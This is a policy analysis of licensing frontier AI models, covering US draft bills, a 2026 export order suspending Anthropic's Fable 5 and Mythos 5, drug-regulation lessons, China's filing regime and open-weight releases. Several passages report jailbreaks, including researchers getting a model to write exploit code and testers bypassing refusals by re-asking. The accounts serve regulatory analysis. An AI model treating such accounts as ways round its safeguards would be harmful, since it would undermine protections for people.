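Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking it. Because the draft would also stop state legislatures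 and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk, Hashim thinks it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now.

Anthropic's draft reflects a reasonable fear that an official who can halt a company's main product without going to court could use that power to punish the company for its politics. The White House's reported interest in supervising CAISI informally adds to this fear. Hashim himself describes the draft as the work of a company that a "capricious executive branch" has targeted. The FRONTIER Act addresses the fear differently, by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

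After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He suggested later proposals would deal with some of the other criticisms.

A combination of the two drafts looks better than either. An official could stop a model for a few weeks without first going to court, because a judge who needs a month to understand the evidence can't prevent a harm that is days away. A court would then review the case without deferring to the official, and weigh the harm of stopping the model against the harm of allowing it. This early review would guard against abuse of the power.

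### Conditions and penalties

Most decisions will fall between granting a licence outright and refusing it. A regulator might allow a model for identified customers but not the public, forbid a particular use, or require the developer to keep logs. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, even though no licensing law was in place.

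The July FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary tailor an emergency order to particular people, purposes or ways of accessing the model. The order would have to state the conditions for ending it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. A developer that had made the repair could apply for release, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. These are good rules for any licensing law, because a company can start on a repair once it knows what is required.

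A penalty has to exceed what the company gains by disobeying. The July text caps the fine at $10 million for each day that someone violates an order. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day. If the forbidden model earned a fifth of that, about $27 million, paying the fine would be cheaper than obeying, at least before counting running costs. The bill makes up for this with prison terms of up to ten years for wilful violations and with court orders to comply. Fines tied to turnover would be another solution.

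### Taking a model off the market

If officials can't withdraw a licence, its value depends entirely on the tests done before they granted it. The European Union relies heavily on oversight after a model's release. The European Commission can demand access to a model already on the market to evaluate it, including after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. A provider that ignores a request to restrict, withdraw or recall its model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

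In Europe, as under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator has to justify intervening. But the Commission only has to show that its request is necessary and appropriate, not that a catastrophe is imminent, so it could act on a slower or less certain danger. It also has no fixed deadline, so a company could sell the model throughout an investigation that lasted months.

Withdrawing a licence works only if the developer can switch the model off. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) announced a bipartisan bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

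Even a regulator that can switch a model off will hesitate to do so once hospitals and banks have built it into their systems, because turning it off overnight could do serious damage. A licence could require the developer to keep its previous model ready as a substitute. Under the July FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would normally also cover modified versions of the model, and any later model that someone subject to the order trained largely on that model's outputs. Otherwise a company could comply by retraining the model slightly and giving it a new name.

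### When a review is worth the delay

A regulator can approve a dangerous model or hold up a safe one, and making one mistake less often usually means making the other more often. A simple calculation shows what the balance depends on. Let *D* be the cost of delaying a model for review, *H* the damage a harmful model does, *q* the share of harmful models that the review catches, and *p* the share of all models that are harmful. The review prevents *p* × *q* × *H* of damage per model on average, so it pays when:

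*p* > *D* / (*q* × *H*)

If a delay costs $0.5 billion, a harmful model causes $100 billion in damage and a review catches half of harmful models, the threshold is 0.5 / (0.5 × 100), or 1%. If companies released 20 such models a year, a 1% rate would mean one harmful model every five years. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Review pays if the share of harmful models exceeds |
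| --- | --- |
| None | 1% |
| Delay costs $2 billion | 4% |
| A harmful model does $10 billion of damage | 10% |
| A harmful model does $1 trillion of damage | 0.1% |
| Review catches 10% of harmful models | 5% |
| Review catches 90% | About 0.6% |
| Withdrawal after release would prevent 60% of the damage anyway | 2.5% |

The size of the damage matters most because estimates of it vary widely. If one person expects at worst a $10 billion cyberattack and another a $1 trillion pandemic, their thresholds for when review is worth its cost differ by a factor of 100, even if they agree about everything else. The last row gives a reason to be stricter with open-weight models. Nobody can withdraw them, so review would be worth its cost at 1% instead of 2.5%.

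The formula leaves out mistaken refusals. If the regulator also wrongly refused 2% of safe models, each worth $20 billion to society, the average cost would rise by about $0.4 billion and the threshold would rise to roughly 1.8%. The formula also uses the same cost of delay for every model. Delaying a model that finds software flaws could do harm beyond lost sales if attackers had a similar model in the meantime.

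Nobody knows the true value of *p*, but a regulator can raise it by choosing which models to review. Suppose one model in a group of 200 is harmful. That share, 0.5%, is too low to justify reviewing them all. If a quick ability test picked out 20 models, including the harmful one, the share among those 20 would be 5%, which would easily justify reviewing them in full. This is the strongest argument for a narrow licence, though it depends on the quick test catching the harmful model.

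The same arithmetic can help set the deadline for a review. If the $0.5 billion is the cost of a three-month review, a one-month review would cost about $0.17 billion and might catch only 20% of harmful models. The two extra months would then cost $0.33 billion and catch another 30%, which is worth it if more than about 1.1% of models are harmful. Between about 0.8% and 1.1%, only the first month is worth the cost.

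Officials may not weigh the two mistakes equally, regardless of the formula. The victims of a dangerous approval are easy to find and can testify before Congress. People who would have benefited from a product that came a year late usually don't know it. This is the standard explanation for why drug regulators are overcautious. An AI regulator might instead approve too readily, since a few very rich companies would notice every week of delay and complain to the White House.

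### What drug approval has shown

Drugs are the best-studied example of this trade-off. The economist Sam Peltzman published the most famous study in 1973, on the rules Congress had passed after thalidomide. These rules required manufacturers to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe, and ended the automatic approval of drugs when the regulator didn't object in time.

Peltzman used the pattern before 1962 to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. The actual number was less than half of that. He then looked at whether the new drugs were better, for example by checking whether doctors and hospitals stopped buying new drugs after trying them, and found little improvement. He estimated that patients' losses from drugs that never appeared were equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases.

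His conclusion is open to two serious objections. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas addressed these objections in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, which tightened its rules later and less. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. So regulation probably reduced innovation, but it can't explain the whole decline.

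The other objection is that many of the old drugs didn't work. The 1962 law also made the FDA check the effectiveness of drugs it had approved since 1938. By 1984 it had judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing some of them for decades, which suggests that buying habits were a poor guide to whether a drug worked.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to targets for how quickly it finished reviews. If the FDA misses a target, the drug isn't automatically approved, but the agency has to answer for the delay when Congress renews the fees. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office. The share of new drugs that manufacturers later withdrew for safety reasons rose only slightly,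 from 3.1% in the eight years before the fees to 3.5% in the eight years after.

Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs under the fees had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the years lost to drugs that later proved unsafe at 56,000, as an extreme upper limit. On these figures, the benefits of speed far outweighed the harm. But Mary Olson found in the same year that faster reviews were associated with more reports of serious side effects.

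Deadlines also seem to have done harm. In 2008, Carpenter (who later wrote about an FDA for AI), Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before its deadline. These drugs had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. Few drugs were withdrawn, so the true figure could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 28. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but a larger 2012 study by Carpenter and others again found more safety problems with drugs approved just before a deadline.

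Overall, this work supports paying for more reviewers but raises doubts about hard deadlines. More staff could let the FDA do the same work sooner, whereas a deadline gives an official with unresolved concerns a reason to stop investigating. The finding is relevant to all the fixed periods in the FRONTIER Act, although a late decision under the Act frees the developer to proceed, which is not the case in drug regulation.

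### Where the comparison with AI fails

A developer may change its model every few weeks, whereas a drug's chemical structure stays the same after approval. The FDA has faced a similar problem with medical devices that use AI. It lets a manufacturer submit a plan of intended changes, with the tests it will run on each, and then make those changes without a new application. A licence for frontier models could allow routine updates in the same way. The July FRONTIER Act lists some changes that may need a fresh assessment, such as releasing a model's weights or letting customers train it further.

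A deeper problem is that AI models have no equivalent of a clinical trial. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, doctors can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. This reasoning works because the people in the trial resemble those who will take the drug later. An evaluator can give a model 3,000 tasks and see no dangerous behaviour, but customers may send 100 million requests a day, and a failure rate of one in 1,000 would then mean 100,000 dangerous responses a day. Attackers also search for requests that elicit dangerous behaviour rather than sending a random sample.

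AI models also differ from drugs in whom they harm. A drug's side effects mostly affect the patient who takes it, and a doctor can report them. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the risks from AI may spread to people who never used the model, and that developers, cloud providers and firms that build products on the model all contribute to those risks. A trial on willing users would not measure the chance that one user in a million uses the model to attack a hospital.

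Even clinical trials can miss serious harms. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 after trials on thousands of patients, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. An FDA scientist, David Graham, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Regulators could detect this harm because known patients had a higher rate of a common illness. If an AI model helped one group make a virus, there would be no such trend to detect beforehand. To guard against that kind of danger, a licence has to depend more on security and limits on access, which an inspector can check, than on the number of safe answers in a test.

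## Approval of AI models in practice in the United States and China

The United States and China both hold some AI models back from the public until officials are satisfied with them, though neither government calls this licensing. China has done this under published rules since August 2023. The US practice developed from a voluntary programme within a few weeks in the summer of 2026.

### A voluntary review

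In May 2026 several large companies agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release. Officials weren't blocking releases under this arrangement, though the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* noted that the reviews could affect how and when a model came out.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners"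 got it, and work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, and the order sets no date for the later public release. If the company in the 1 March example gave officials its finished model on 29 May, partners could have it by 28 June, but the public might wait much longer. The order also doesn't require officials to reach any decision by the end of the 30 days.

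Trump said that the order did not authorise a compulsory licence or "preclearance". But the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that the order, although formally voluntary, set up a significant system for reviewing models before release. Ten days later, the government showed that it could also stop a model by other means.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive security work.

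On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to export or transfer Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Giving a foreign national access counted as an export, even inside the United States and even if that person worked for Anthropic. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

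The two sides disagree about the reason. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that could make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The letter gave no details of the concern.

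An administration official gave another reason in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could address a jailbreak with a better filter, but it couldn't fix the government's networks by changing the model. Without a written reason, the company couldn't know which problem it had to solve.

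Anthropic had already done much of what the executive order encourages. In the weeks before the launch, it worked with the US government, the UK's AISI and others, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. The company received a compulsory order three days after release, despite having taken part in this voluntary review.

Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company was fighting that decision in court. Law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. A regulator that publishes no standard will find it hard to refute the accusation that the order was a punishment, though these facts don't prove it.

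### What changed before the models came back

The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. An annex named the organisations, which Reddie (2026) describes as major American firms and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

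On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them, meaning the risk that the technology would reach the wrong people. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of the work in between. The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, who got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, and all eight produced the same demonstration. They included much weaker Anthropic models, two models from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot.

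Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and blocks suspicious ones. It stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model, but it also blocks more innocent coding requests. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

This makes the decision hard to explain. If the old safeguards were already that good, it isn't clear which requirement the models failed on 12 June and met on 30 June. And if every other model could do the same thing, withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from attackers. Both points rely on Anthropic's account, and the company had an obvious interest in showing that its model was safe. The Commerce Department hasn't published an assessment that would let anyone check that account.

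The settlement covered much more than the jailbreak. Anthropic promised designated officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. The law firm Spencer Fane quotes the final letter, in which Commerce reserves the right to require a licence again if Anthropic fails "to adhere to its commitments". These promises therefore work much like licence conditions, although Congress never decided what those conditions could be.

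### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security normally adds items to a public list. It can also require a single company to get a licence by sending it an "is informed" letter, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies hadn't reviewed the Anthropic order and didn't have to.

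The letter applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If an American company shows a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer in Texas, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule applies only if the company "releases" technology or source code to the foreigner. The legal dispute is about whether letting someone type a question into Fable 5 and read the answer counts as a release.

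Rozenshtein separates the possible targets of such a control:

- **The weights** fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them. A control on weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of those who might fix the problem.
- **Particular answers** might count as technology if they contained information needed to develop something the regulations already control, such as software for cyberattacks. That argument covers dangerous answers and leaves out recipes and homework.
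- **Access to the running model** is the hardest to fit. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology over the internet. Its members evidently thought that existing law didn't go that far.

The letter targeted the models as a whole. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why this looks doubtful. In 2016 the bureau said that potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable 5 user sees neither the weights nor the source code.

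The government's best reply is that a foreign company could use distillation, training a copy on the model's answers, so access would eventually give away what the weights contain. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. But ordinary software raises the same difficulty, and the deemed-export rule still exempts finished programs even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work back from one to its source code.

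Commerce also cited a provision about military intelligence in a specific group of countries, including China and Russia, yet the letter applied equally to foreigners of every nationality, civilians included. Commerce cited a second provision, on interim controls for emerging technology, which is broader but still concerns exports.

The critics have the stronger argument, but it made no difference in June. Anthropic said it disagreed with the order but complied within hours. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. The 2018 export control law exempts these decisions from the usual statute on court review of federal agencies, which leaves a challenger with narrower claims, and a developer losing sales every day has little reason to wait for a ruling.

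### Releases after the Fable order

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. The day before, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to release it first to a small group of approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and gave about 20 companies access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

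Accounts of who chose these companies differ slightly. Axios wrote that the government had approved them. OpenAI said only, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, that the companies' participation "has been shared with the government". It added that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from defenders and everyone else. The administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

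In mid-July the US government started a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, through which companies and agencies would find and fix software flaws. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited an unnamed person who said future early-access programmes would need explicit approval for each partner. A White House official denied this and said release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

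The framework required by the executive order was ready at the start of August. Fortune (2026) reported that officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August, and that the companies present agreed to it. The White House decided not to publish the framework, and the threshold for a covered model is classified. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that the framework itself is not classified, but that only participating companies would get the details.

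Part of the White House framework for government review of AI models leaked. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability but exempts American open-weight models. The rules would probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX might fall outside them. People familiar with the framework worried that companies and officials could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently.

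There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and the questions might show foreign spies which attacks the NSA fears most. Neither reason applies to the rules for choosing trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that a standards agency publish those rules. It also objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, and recommends that independent research centres with security clearance check the NSA's work.

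The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) had cited reports that the UK's AISI wouldn't get to test the two companies' new models. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, so an American review that excluded AISI would lose one of the few outside bodies able to catch the review's mistakes.

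The September accord between Trump and the companies brought in auditors but no approval procedure. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, adopted its charter on 15 October. The charter gives it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. The task force also plans a system for companies to report incidents. It didn't discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

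### Whether approval is now required in effect

Formally, the framework is not a licence, because a developer that hears nothing from the government can release its model. The Center for American Progress argues that it has become one in practice, because companies saw what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, which is on the political right, reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

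The evidence is mainly two cases that fit the claim well. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause its release. The export order followed. OpenAI received a request two weeks later and complied. Industry executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky.

A rough calculation shows how likely a shutdown must seem for a company to do better by waiting for the government's go-ahead. OpenAI waited 12 days for it after its limited launch, and the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 lasted 19 days. If a day of waiting cost as much as a day of shutdown, waiting would be the better choice only if the company put the chance of a shutdown above 12/19, or about 63%. But a shutdown costs more per day, because customers have already built the model into their products. If it costs three times as much, the threshold falls to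 about 21%, and after June few executives would put the chance lower than that.

In practice, approval seems to be necessary for a closed model near the top of the field from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It doesn't seem to be necessary for open-weight models or for companies below the threshold, so "a licensing system for AI" is too broad a description. The arrangement also depends on the administration's willingness to use a doubtful legal power again. A court ruling against that power would immediately weaken the arrangement, and a statute such as the proposed MONITOR Act would replace it with a legal duty.

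The secrecy makes the claim hard to test further. The public might not know if officials have asked for other delays since July and companies have quietly agreed, or if a company has refused and faced no consequences.

### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other bodies issued in July 2023, took effect on 15 August that year. Article 17 requires providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. In practice, almost any chatbot open to the public falls under this article.

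The provider first tests its service or hires someone to do so. It sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC, along with the rules it gave the people who labelled its training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials check the documents and try out the model themselves. If they are satisfied, they send the file to the CAC in Beijing, which publishes the names of the services that pass. A company that builds an app on somebody else's approved model only has to register with the provincial office.

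This procedure works as a licence for the service, because the provider has to wait until the CAC accepts its filing. The Chinese name, *bei'an*, means putting something on file, which normally needs no permission. Regulators enforce the procedure, and in 2024 a local office in Chongqing ordered a company to stop offering ChatGPT through its website because it had done so without an assessment.

The Measures set no deadline for the decision. Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the rules took effect, but later applicants have commonly reported waits of several months. In 2024 the Financial Times described a company that failed its first attempt, received no clear explanation, and asked other companies what to change. It passed on its second attempt, after months.

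Even so, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 302 AI services by the end of 2024, and the total passed 700 during 2025. It grew by about eight a week that year, although many of the services are specialised ones built on a few large models.

### What the Chinese tests measure

China's national cybersecurity standards committee published detailed instructions for the assessment in early 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. One group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights such as privacy, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical advice.

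It sets numerical pass marks:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

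The last row prevents a developer from passing the other tests on answers by making its model refuse anything remotely sensitive. The American process has no published limit of this kind. Anthropic was allowed to bring back Fable 5 with a filter that blocks more harmless requests, and nobody outside the process knows how many it could have blocked and still been approved.

But the pass marks show that the tests were designed for a different sort of danger. A service can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable for insults or false rumours, but it would be absurd for instructions on making a virus more contagious. The document calls for providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malicious software or help make weapons, but it sets no test for any of this. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in 2025,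 discusses such dangers at greater length but isn't binding.

The Measures also exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. No one needs the CAC's permission for a training run or for internal deployment. The assessment covers a public service's training data, but only once the provider wants to launch the service. Publishing weights doesn't appear to require a filing either, since the rules cover services. Someone who used those weights to run a public chatbot in China would have to file.

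In 2023, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment traced the origins of China's AI rules and found that controlling information was a central aim. The legal scholar Angela Zhang argued in 2024 that regulators had also been lenient towards the industry because the state wants it to grow. The two claims are compatible, since a system can be strict about what a chatbot says on politics and lenient about almost everything else.

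### The two systems side by side

| | United States since June 2026 | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A closed American model above a classified level of hacking ability | A generative AI service offered to the public in mainland China |
| Published criteria | None | Detailed sample sizes and pass marks, though officials also run tests of their own |
| Deadline | Up to 30 days of government access before partners get the model, and none for a decision | None, and often several months in practice |
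| Appeal | The executive order creates no rights in court, and export law allows little review | None in the Measures, so a company must rely on general administrative law |
| Expertise | The NSA and CAISI, strongest on hacking | Internet regulators, strongest on online content |
| Main purpose | Keep dangerous hacking ability from criminals and hostile states | Control what services tell the public |

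Appeals are a weak safeguard in both countries because a company can challenge a refusal more easily than a delay. If a Chinese filing stalls or a White House office asks for a little more time, the company may have no formal decision to take to court.

The purposes of American and Chinese approval could also move closer together. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an American administration able to delay a release could demand concessions on what a model may say. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, worries about similar demands made in secret. There is no public evidence that officials have made such demands, but neither the order nor the unpublished framework offers much protection against them.

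### What a statutory licence could learn from them

These cases show that a government can review models before release without bringing the industry to a halt. Review delayed OpenAI by 12 days. Chinese developers have filed hundreds of services and kept improving their models, and CNBC reported in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The cases don't show that the burden of approval is small, because no one can observe how fast the same companies would have moved without it, and because a serious search for dangerous abilities would demand more of a developer than a check on political answers does.

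China's experience also suggests that published tests let a regulator handle many applications, probably because the results are easy to score. An evaluator can decide in a minute whether an answer insults an ethnic group, but may need weeks to determine whether a model can break into a hospital's computer network. A law for frontier models could copy the published procedure, and perhaps the limit on needless refusals, but reviews would probably take longer.

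The American case is more useful than the Chinese one for understanding abuse and error. Most of what went wrong in June was procedural. The letter gave no reasons, the standard was unknown, and no neutral body reviewed the evidence first. A statute can fix each of these problems, so the Fable order counts much more against licensing by letter than against licensing in general. Days before the order, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued that the government should be able to block models with unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A sceptic could answer that the same officials would run the statutory scheme, and that a hostile administration can abuse a good procedure too.

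The American and Chinese cases cannot show whether licensing prevents catastrophes. No one has demonstrated that a model held back in either country would have caused serious harm, so there is no way to estimate how many dangerous models such reviews catch. Both systems also begin too late to address some dangers. For example, neither would have required anyone to get permission to run the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

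A statute would also have to specify how severe a jailbreak must be to justify the government withdrawing a model, which was the technical question behind the June dispute. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily someone could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score close to zero for added ability. A regulator could adopt something like this scale, but it should set the threshold for withdrawal itself, because the companies drafting the scale would lose sales if their models were withdrawn.

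## Open-weight models, foreign developers and training without a licence

A licence binds companies that apply for one and remain within the regulator's reach. Licensing gives the regulator much less control over a model anyone can download, a developer in another country, or a company that trains in secret.

### Releasing the weights

Withdrawing the licence of an open-weight model achieves very little, because copies that have already been downloaded can't be recalled. Even safeguards that carry over to the copies, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, are often easy to undo, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task in AISI's tests, but the testers got past the refusals just by asking again.

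Any real control has to come before release, which is the argument for a separate licence to publish a model's weights. A developer already licensed to sell access to the model would need this second licence too. The regulator would test the model after skilled people had removed its refusals and trained it further, since some users will do both. It would then assess how much the model adds to what attackers can already download. It would disregard any filters that had justified licensing the same model on the company's own servers.

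The regulator could also allow release in steps. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue for a path between fully open and fully closed models. For example, a developer might run the model on its own servers for three months, then give the weights to vetted laboratories, and publish them only if nothing alarming had turned up. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) point out that each component of an AI system can be more or less open. A developer that couldn't publish its weights could still publish its code or data.

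The White House framework currently exempts American open-weight models from review. A developer whose model is near the threshold can therefore avoid scrutiny by publishing the model's weights, even though this is the only form of release that nobody can reverse.

There are good arguments against a release licence. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, needs the weights. A hospital can also run an open model on its own computers, so its data stays there and the developer can't change or retire the model once the hospital has built it into its systems. A licence could exempt researchers, but someone would have to decide who qualifies, and a student at a little-known university would probably be the last to get access.

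Another argument for open weights is that outsiders can find flaws, as they do in open-source software by reading the code. This argument is weaker for weights because nobody can read them. Outsiders can test and retrain an open model, and often learn a lot, but the developer can't repair copies already downloaded. Openness can still help defenders, as it did when Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 during the July break-in. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

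Supporters of open weights also want power over the technology to be more widely shared. Anyone who relies on a closed model depends on its owner's prices and rules and, since June 2026, on the Commerce Secretary. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) says open weights give Americans more control over technology they rely on. OpenAI and Google later signed it, but Anthropic and Amazon hadn't when ComplexDiscovery counted 77 signatories. Dille (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also urged lawmakers in December to preserve access to open-weight models.

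These arguments are strong against a ban, or against licensing every open model, but weaker against reviewing the few that would give attackers a serious new ability. An article in Tech Policy Press likewise calls a ban a terrible idea but rejects the conclusion that open models should be exempt from duties to reduce risk.

Licensing can therefore still work for open-weight models, but the review must come before the weights are published and must assess the model without its safeguards. Developers might accept this more readily if they got something in return. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights. Safe harbours normally shield a company from liability if it meets set conditions, and passing a release review could be one of them.

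### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, requiring a licence to publish weights might conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. If publishing weights is speech, the requirement is a "prior restraint", a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak, and courts are especially suspicious of such rules.

The best-known precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and a paper about it. Export rules treated encryption much like a weapon, so he needed permission from the State Department, which refused. Bernstein sued and won, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed that the source code was protected speech, because cryptographers use code to express ideas to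 one another, much as mathematicians use equations.

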